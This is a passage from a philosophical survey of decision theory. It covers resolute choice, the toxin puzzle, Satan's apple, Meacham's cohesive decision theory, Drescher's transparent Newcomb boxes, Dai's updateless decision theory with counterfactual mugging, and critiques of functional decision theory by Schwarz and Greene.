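In the Allais tree, the agent's plan conflicts with her later choice because her preferences violate expected utility theory. Standard UDT keeps expected utility, and nobody in the tree predicts the agent's choice. For an agent who follows UDT, the best policy therefore agrees with the best act when she reaches the later choice, and she doesn't need to be resolute. The hitchhiker, by contrast, can have preferences that satisfy expected utility theory, and his conflict arises because the driver predicts what he will do.

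Another difference is that a resolute agent updates her beliefs in the usual way and then honours a plan she actually made, whereas a follower of UDT need not have made any plan. Suppose the traveller never thought about paying until he stood at the cash machine, and the driver picked him up because she could tell that he would pay. He has no resolution to honour, but under UDT he should still pay.

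The *toxin puzzle*, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983, bears on both views. A millionaire will give someone a million dollars if she now forms the intention to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a day or two. She gets the money for the intention alone, so when the time comes to drink, drinking can only make her ill.

As Verbeek explains, a sophisticated chooser can't form the intention, because she knows that she will have no reason to drink. A naive chooser might form it, but the millionaire will see that her plans are worthless. Only a resolute chooser is believable, and she drinks. UDT also tells her to drink if the millionaire can reliably tell what she will do, because the policy of drinking brings a million dollars and a brief illness, while refusing brings nothing.

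UDT and resolute choice could still give different verdicts. Suppose the millionaire's test detected only how the agent felt at midnight, and people who passed it often didn't drink. The money would then no longer depend on her policy about drinking, so UDT would give her no reason to drink. A resolute agent who had sincerely planned to drink would still have a reason to do so, because that was her plan.

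### Acting against one's preferences

Many decision theorists doubt that resolute choice is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), revised in August 2025, argues that choosing against one's preferences to honour an earlier plan seems to defy the notion of a preference. If the agent cares about keeping to her plans, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and she is doing what she now most prefers. If she isn't free to choose when the time comes, the example isn't one of resolute choice. The entry therefore assumes that rational agents are sophisticated.

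McClennen's 1988 account avoids the charge that a resolute chooser acts against her preferences, since she now prefers the act she planned. But on this account the plan changes how she ranks her acts, and a critic will ask what justifies that change. The fact that she made the plan can't be the whole justification, or even a foolish plan would justify it. McClennen has to appeal to the benefits of being someone whose plans change her preferences in this way.

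Defenders of preferences like those in the Allais tree also disagree about whether they need resoluteness. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends a theory on which a rational agent may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. She argues that such agents can be rational over time whether they are sophisticated or resolute. Rachael Briggs replies that sophisticated choice does not show them to be rational. If Briggs is right, they have more reason to be resolute.

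### Does success justify a way of choosing?

The argument that resolute agents do better assumes that doing better makes a way of choosing rational. David Velleman objected that this begs the question. If a person selects her way of choosing by its results, she is already making a choice, which requires a standard of rational choice. Verbeek thinks the objection works only if accepting a way of choosing is like accepting a belief, where acceptance should depend on whether the belief is true. Someone who thinks that only success matters will deny that the two are alike.

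Gauthier argued that, at the moment of action, nobody can see both that an act will make her life go better and that procedures aimed at success count against it. A person may, however, be able to see that her life would go better if she held some badly supported belief. Verbeek's example is someone in Stalin's Russia who would be safer if she believed everything the Party claimed.

Verbeek replies that this compares the wrong things. Because belief aims at truth as action aims at success, the comparison should be with someone who knowingly gets closer to the truth by ignoring procedures aimed at truth. No one could do this, because once she recognised that a belief was true, she would accept it by following those procedures. By the same parallel, a way of choosing can be rational and still fail, just as a well-supported belief can be false. Verbeek concludes that success is neither necessary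 nor sufficient to justify a way of choosing, although an agent must at least have good reason to expect success.

He adds a difficulty for agents whose preferences shift with the options available. Suppose someone picks A when she can have A, B or C, but picks C when only A and C are left. A resolute chooser gets A, but it is unclear why that counts as success, since her preferences may form a cycle in which no outcome is best.

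This is a serious problem for resoluteness in the simple Allais tree, where the earlier and later selves disagree about what counts as doing well. It is less serious in Jaffray's example, where the sophisticated chooser is worse off however the coin and the ball turn out. It is not a problem in the toxin puzzle or the hitchhiker's case, where the agent's preferences among outcomes never change. Velleman's objection, however, applies to all four cases.

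### Satan's apple

Binding can help someone who expects her values to change. Ulysses, for example, had himself tied to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to stay with them. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that an agent may need to bind herself even if her values stay the same and she is rational throughout.

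Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she answers every offer in a finite time. She likes apple, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. In a version with numbers, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. Taking every piece gives her 1 − 10 = −9, compared with 0 for taking none.

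Satan points out that whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking the first. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple without being expelled. If she takes infinitely many others, God will expel her anyway. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all.

If Eve can settle everything in a single choice, Arntzenius and colleagues say she should take some large finite number of pieces. There is no best number, since one more is always better, but she has no reason to take them all. If she has to decide piece by piece, cannot bind herself, and is sure that none of her choices will influence later ones, they conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. Planning to stop after a million doesn't help, because when the next piece comes she will do better to take it.

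To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece for her. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. An evidential decision theorist might see a refusal as a sign that similar advisors will refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues accept CDT and reject this reasoning. They think agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

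A resolute Eve would take her million pieces and stop, but her resolve would have to be extraordinary. If she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, independently of the others, she would almost certainly take infinitely many. Arntzenius and colleagues make the same point about binding.

Eve's case differs from both the Allais tree and the hitchhiker's. Her preferences fit expected utility theory, and nobody predicts her choices. The trouble is that she gets infinitely many offers, so choices that are each an improvement can together lead to disaster.

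### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, thinks this is too lenient on standard decision theory. He attributes to Arntzenius and colleagues what he calls the Binding Principle, according to which a theory's bad results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. He objects that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, with more options. A theory's success on that problem doesn't excuse what it recommends to an Eve who lacks those options.

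Meacham draws a comparison with a familiar defence of CDT. A man will die if he goes to the city where Death, an excellent predictor, expects to find him. Under CDT, as soon as he leans towards one city, the other looks better. Defenders sometimes reply that the instability disappears if he can choose by a random device whose outcome Death can't foresee. But such a device would give him a 50% chance of surviving, where before he had almost none. Adding it changes the problem and leaves the original one unsolved.

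He grants that a theory would have an excuse if no rule could do better without binding. But some rules can. He calls his own example *cohesive decision theory*. A comprehensive strategy $s$ assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a problem includes her beliefs at the time. Its value is

$$\text{CoEU}(s)=\sum_i ic(w_i:s)\,iu(w_i).$$

Here $iu(w_i)$ is the utility she initially gives to the possible world $w_i$, and $ic(w_i:s)$ is the probability she initially gives to that world on the supposition that she follows $s$. She should do whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation, which is what she would have bound herself to do. (In Eve's case no strategy is best, so Meacham lets her follow one that is good enough.)

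Unlike McClennen's theory, this one doesn't require willpower or an earlier plan. An agent who has never thought about her problem before can still ask which strategy was best according to her initial beliefs.

Some critics asked Meacham why an agent should rely on her earlier beliefs when she now knows more. He replies that what she has learned still matters, because the strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs. If the critics mean that an act is reasonable only if it has the highest expected utility by her current beliefs, they are assuming the standard theory, which he is questioning. He thinks we should choose between the theories by asking which gives more plausible verdicts overall.

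Some of his theory's verdicts are unattractive. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to give in and drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so according to cohesive decision theory she should go. Each strategy is evaluated on the supposition that she follows it, which leaves out the chance that she won't. A sophisticated chooser would take that chance into account and stay at home.

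Meacham also has to say what the agent's initial beliefs are. Using her first beliefs as an infant seems arbitrary, and he prefers the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence. This raises the question of whether everyone should have the same initial probabilities.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory is very close to UDT. Both evaluate whole policies using probabilities that the agent has not updated, and both allow policies that respond to what the agent observes. They differ over what to suppose when evaluating a policy. Cohesive decision theory has a causal and an evidential version, and under both the hitchhiker should pay if the driver reads his face. Suppose instead that the driver relied on a perfect forecast of the hitchhiker's behaviour, made before he was born. Under the causal version he should refuse, because nothing he does can affect the forecast. Under the evidential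 version he should pay, because following a strategy of paying is evidence of a favourable forecast. He should also pay under Dai's UDT, but for a different reason. UDT evaluates a possible output of his decision procedure by supposing that the procedure produces it, and an accurate forecast of the procedure depends on that output.

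## Drescher's transparent boxes and the step to updateless decision theory

Under UDT, a hitchhiker can take account of a forecast that his actions won't affect. Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, had already defended such choices in *Good and Real* (2006), a book about how minds, choices and ethics fit into a mechanical universe. He repeated the argument in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*.

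### Choosing what one cannot cause

Drescher first asks whether anyone can make choices if the laws of physics fix everything in advance. He imagines a computer program that simulates a small world. An agent in this world works out that it would get fruit if it went right and fall off a cliff if it went left. It prefers the fruit, so it goes right. The program fixed this outcome from the start, but the agent still compared what would happen under each act and used the comparison to pick one. Drescher thinks that choosing is this kind of computation. Tom Clark, in a 2006 review of *Good and Real*, quotes the book's comparison with a motor, which still exerts force even if the outcome is predetermined.

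The agent never goes left, but it has to consider what would be true if it did. Drescher calls this the "would be if" relation, and he thinks it can hold without causation. Suppose the universe is deterministic. Let P be true of its total state at some moment if and only if the laws of physics imply that Drescher's right hand is raised a billion years later. If he wants P to have been true a billion years ago, he only has to raise his hand. Raising it doesn't change the past or cause anything in it, but P would have been true if he raised it and false if he lowered it. He concludes that he has exactly as much choice about P as about his hand.

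One could reply that P is a fact about the hand, described indirectly, and that nobody has a serious reason to care about it. But in Newcomb's problem, a lot of money depends on a past fact of this kind.

### Newcomb's problem, with closed and open boxes

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In Drescher's version, the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the agent and his surroundings and simulates them faster than real time.

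A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because the contents are already settled and the second box adds $1,000 either way. A follower of EDT takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that it contains the $1 million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box can expect $990,000, and people who take both can expect $11,000.

Drescher takes one box, for the same reason that he could choose whether P was true. If he took only the opaque box, the earlier state of the world would have been one that led him to do so, and the predictor would have put the million in it. Some defenders of taking both boxes say the problem is rigged against rational people, like an exam that gives marks only for wrong answers. Drescher replies that the person taking the exam doesn't know about the marking scheme, whereas the agent knows how the predictor fills the boxes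 and can act on that knowledge.

Drescher then makes both boxes transparent. The predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing the million, and puts it in the box only if the agent would leave the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Drescher with this problem, but Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points to an earlier version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In their version, the subject looks in the opaque box first and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well.

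Suppose the agent sees the million. Followers of CDT and EDT now agree that he should take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Drescher would still leave the $1,000. He grants that the million is in front of him and won't disappear. But he says that if he took both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would not be there. He admitted that he couldn't argue decisively for such a counterintuitive conclusion in a short talk, but he pointed out that people who accept it do better than people who reject it, since the latter never see the million.

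The transparent version applies the "would be if" relation to a harder case than the earlier examples did. When Drescher wonders whether to raise his hand, he cannot tell from anything he has observed whether P was true, but here he has to suppose that a box he can see is full would have been empty.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to ethics

Super-accurate predictors don't exist, so Drescher turns to a prisoner's dilemma without one. Two players each write down "cooperate" or "defect". They get $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Each cares only about her own payoff in this one game, and defecting earns her $1 more whatever the other player does.

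Drescher adds that both players are good enough at reasoning to find the correct solution, and that both know this. He argues that if he were to cooperate, cooperating would be what correct solvers do, so the other player would cooperate too. He compares this to predicting someone's answer to a sum by doing the sum oneself. The choice is then between $99 and $1, so he cooperates.

A defender of defecting can accept that both players will find the correct answer and still say that the answer is to defect. On this view, a player who cooperated would be making a mistake, and there is no reason to think the other would make it too. Whether this defense succeeds depends on whether a player should hold the other's reasoning fixed when considering a different choice.

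Drescher extends the argument to cases where a person helps some people and is helped by others. Her decision whether to help a stranger may resemble other people's decisions whether to help her. On Drescher's view, this can give her a reason to help even if her benefactors will never find out, and even if they have already helped her. The agent in front of the transparent boxes likewise acts for the sake of a million that is already there. Drescher likens the result to the Golden Rule and to Kant's categorical imperative.

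Like Gauthier, Drescher hoped to derive much of ethics from each person's own goals. Gauthier's cooperators need others to be able to tell how they are disposed to act, whereas Drescher's need others to reason as they do. He acknowledged that his argument assumes perfectly rational people who know each other to be rational, which Douglas Hofstadter called "superrationality". He knew of no fully satisfactory way to extend the argument to ordinary people, whose choices are only loosely connected to one another's.

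### The missing theory

Drescher also said that a convincing case would need a theory of the "would be if" relation, which he didn't have. David Lewis and Judea Pearl had each formalized such conditionals, but he wasn't sure that either account was the right one for making choices. He described the book's proposal as a sketch of a modified evidentialist theory. It relies on what he calls a *subjunctive means-end relation*, a link between an act and a goal that the act doesn't cause.

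A reviewer of *Good and Real* on the Bayesian Investor blog (2009) agreed with Drescher's conclusions but not with this relation, which is supposed to lie between causation and correlation. The reviewer objected that it behaves so much like causation that it is hard to see why it should count as more than a correlation unless it is causation, and preferred to say that taking one box causes the money to be there. John Leslie (1991) had earlier used the term "quasi-causation" for cases like these. For example, someone with a perfect clone who kills a bird with a stone ensures that the clone kills one too.

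Wei Dai couldn't make sense of the subjunctive relation either. He later reported that Drescher had told him he now considered the book's approach to decision theory inadequate and was looking for a new one. According to Dai, Drescher seemed to find UDT more promising but thought it might not be right either.

### Dai's algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes the agent as a computer program, S, that has access to its own source code. S receives an input X, containing all its memories and perceptions, and returns an output Y. Dai treats the universe as another program, which runs S as part of itself. The agent works out what would follow if S returned Y on input X.

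If S returns Y on input X, then every copy of S, and every program logically equivalent to S, also returns Y on input X. This rule applies to a predictor's accurate model of the agent as well as to the agent itself, so Dai doesn't need a separate relation between an act and the past.

The agent may be unsure which program describes its universe, so it has a list of programs $P_1, P_2, \ldots$ that it cares about. Write $E_i$ for the complete history of what happens when $P_i$ runs, and $U$ for the agent's utility function over these histories. For each possible output $Y$, the agent forms a probability distribution $P_Y$ over the histories, and it returns the output that maximizes

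$$\sum P_Y(E_1,E_2,\ldots)\,U(E_1,E_2,\ldots).$$

The agent uses X only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, never to revise the probabilities of the programs. It can ignore any program in which S never receives X and nothing depends on what S would do with X. In ordinary cases, ignoring these programs has the same effect as updating. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls, where the agent has to give the probability that each ball drawn will be red and is scored for accuracy. The best rule is to report the proportion of red among the remaining balls, so after one red ball the agent reports 4/9, as it would if it updated.

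The results differ when a program contains a prediction of what S would do on input X but never gives S that input. An agent who updates on X ignores this program because it isn't her own world, while Dai's agent still counts what happens in it.

This shows where Drescher's missing theory is needed but doesn't supply it. If S in fact returns one output, it is mathematically impossible for S to return another on the same input, yet the agent has to judge what would follow if it did. Dai assigns this judgment to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and says that how to handle mathematical uncertainty is an open problem. FDT has the same gap. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz notes that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends taking one box, then by the usual rules of proof, supposing that it recommends taking both implies that the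 large box is empty and that it contains a million. Yudkowsky and Soares call this difficulty technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

Dai's 2009 algorithm also chooses an output for one input at a time. In February 2010 he revised it to choose a whole policy at once, which is how people now usually describe UDT.

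### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first example is *counterfactual mugging*. He credits Vladimir Nesov with both the problem and the idea of solving it without updating. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives him $10,000, provided she predicts that he would have paid had it landed heads. The agent starts with $100, and the coin lands heads.

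Dai writes the problem as a short program that runs once for each result of the coin. If the predictor is accurate and utility is equal to money, the agent's expected balance is:

- Paying: ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050.
- Refusing: ½ × $100 + ½ × $100 = $100.

So Dai's agent pays. Paying is the better policy even if the predictor isn't very good, as long as it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

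An agent who has updated on heads sees only that he will have nothing if he pays and $100 if he refuses. The hitchhiker at the cash machine and the agent looking at the million have at least got something for their money, but someone who pays after heads gets nothing in return, then or later.

The reasoning in Drescher's talk doesn't seem to require him to pay the $100. In front of the transparent boxes, he sets aside what he sees because it depends on his choice. If he were going to take both boxes, he would have seen an empty one. The coin doesn't depend on his choice. If he refused to pay, it would still have landed heads, and he would be $100 richer. To conclude that he should pay, one has to add that he should still assign tails a probability of one half after seeing heads.

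Drescher did accept this further step. In an online discussion of Dai's theory, he pointed out that his book includes a version of Newcomb's problem with a coin toss and two simulations. The agent finds the large box empty, and Drescher argues that the agent should still leave the $1,000, for the sake of a larger reward he would have received if the coin had landed the other way. Drescher said that he and Nesov both used the coin's original probabilities, but that Nesov's example was simpler and the analysis by Nesov, Dai and others was more formal than his.

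He added that giving up the money is easier to justify if the coin toss is a quantum event and the many-worlds interpretation is true, as he argues in the book. The coin then lands tails in another branch of the universe, so the original probabilities describe something physically real. If the many-worlds interpretation is false, the agent gives up the money for a benefit that doesn't exist in any branch.

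### Why the boxes and the hitchhiker are the same problem

Yudkowsky and Soares consider leaving the $1,000 "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. The driver and the predictor each provide a benefit worth $1 million only if they predict that the agent will later give up $1,000, either in the city or in front of two full boxes. The best policy is the same in both cases, although the payoffs differ slightly, because someone who finds the large box empty can still take $1,000, whereas a traveller left in the desert gets nothing. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, a policy of leaving the $1,000 when the large box is full yields about $990,010 on average, and a policy of always taking both boxes yields $11,000.

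Many people nevertheless think that the traveller should pay and that the agent should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing misleads them, because the money is vivid in one story and death in the other, and because a traveller who refuses to pay also betrays someone who saved his life. They conclude that we should put little trust in such intuitions. But the betrayal might be a good reason to pay, and Parfit left room for reasons other than the advantage of being trustworthy. The transparent boxes involve no promise or rescue, so they are a better test of whether advantage alone is enough.

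Yudkowsky and Soares say that many people have explored ideas similar to FDT, and name Wolfgang Spohn, Meacham, Dai, Drescher, Gauthier (for his 1994 article) and Yudkowsky himself. Their argument from precommitment, which has much in common with Meacham's proposal, applies directly to the transparent boxes. Followers of CDT and EDT who knew in advance that they would face the boxes would bind themselves to leave the $1,000. Binding takes foresight and may cost money, but an agent who predictably acts as if she had bound herself gets the same benefit without the foresight or the expense. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a correct theory should recommend its own use, whereas CDT recommends that its followers stop using it in future problems of this kind. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this and say that such inconsistency over time is rational.

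A follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the large box is full, because without that information she would leave the $1,000 and probably get the million. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a rational agent should expect to lose by learning something true.

They say that both arguments get their force from a simpler one, which is that followers of FDT end up with more utility.

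### Do followers of FDT really do better?

Schwarz wrote his criticism after refereeing an earlier version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He complained, among other things, that the paper mentioned neither *Morals by Agreement* nor a similar theory by Justin Fisher. His main example is blackmail. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never be in a similar situation again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Under FDT the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

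A commenter replied in 2022 that followers of FDT would pay a small enough sum if the blackmailer sometimes made mistakes. This is right, and it means the example needs a more reliable blackmailer than it seems to. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million and people who pay always receive a demand, refusing is the better policy only if people who refuse receive a demand less than one time in a million. Schwarz answered that a blackmailer this reliable is still possible, and that the victim should pay even then.

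Schwarz also disputes that followers of FDT do better. Among people who have been blackmailed, those who pay do much better than those who refuse. Among people who see the million, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. Followers of FDT do better only if one also counts how often people end up in each situation. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count this, but he doesn't think it settles what the agent should do once she is in one of these situations. The engineer could also build a follower of CDT who is too proud to give in to blackmail and cares about other people. This agent would still take both boxes, but almost nobody ever faces that choice.

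Another commenter objected in 2019 that if the predictors are perfect, the situations in which followers of CDT do better can't occur. Schwarz replied that he had always meant fallible predictors. A LessWrong user called dxu argued that a victim who refuses is very probably only a hypothetical version of herself in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Drescher's argument doesn't need the agent to doubt that he is real, because the agent accepts that the million is there and asks only what would have been the case if he had chosen differently.

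An exchange under Schwarz's article includes a more everyday version of the transparent boxes. Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she would have given him only $10 if she hadn't worked out that, under FDT, he should return the $9. FDT recommends this because Fred ends up with $11 instead of $10, even though he already has the $20 and Alice can't make him pay. Fewer people may feel that he should return the money than in the cases where a million dollars or a death in the desert is at stake.

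Greene explains the disagreement by comparing decision theory to testing a medicine, where the result depends on what one varies. Taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more if one varies the act and holds the prediction fixed. But if one varies the decision theory that people use and lets the predictor respond, people whose theory recommends one box end up far richer. Both results are correct, and the dispute is over which experiment shows what is rational. Greene prefers to vary the theory, because once differences in ability, belief and luck are removed, it seems odd that being rational should make people worse off.

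One of Schwarz's objections was that someone might set out to punish followers of FDT. Greene answers it by excluding as unfair any test that rewards or punishes people for the theory they use. Such a test would be like poisoning everyone who takes a medicine, which wouldn't show that the medicine doesn't work. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor responds only to what she expects people to do. But Greene's rules don't give someone who already sees the million a reason to care about the average result for people who use her theory.

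Greene's test also has a limit that UDT lacks. It measures what adopting a theory causes, so it can't favour taking one box if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born. Greene raises a related problem for the causal version of Meacham's theory. Suppose the prediction takes place at noon on July 1, 2017. The best strategy depends on whether the agent comes before or after that moment, which she has to judge without using any of her evidence. If the probability that she comes before it is less than about one in a thousand, she should take both boxes. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid the problem, because it relies on the output of the agent's decision procedure rather than on causes and times.
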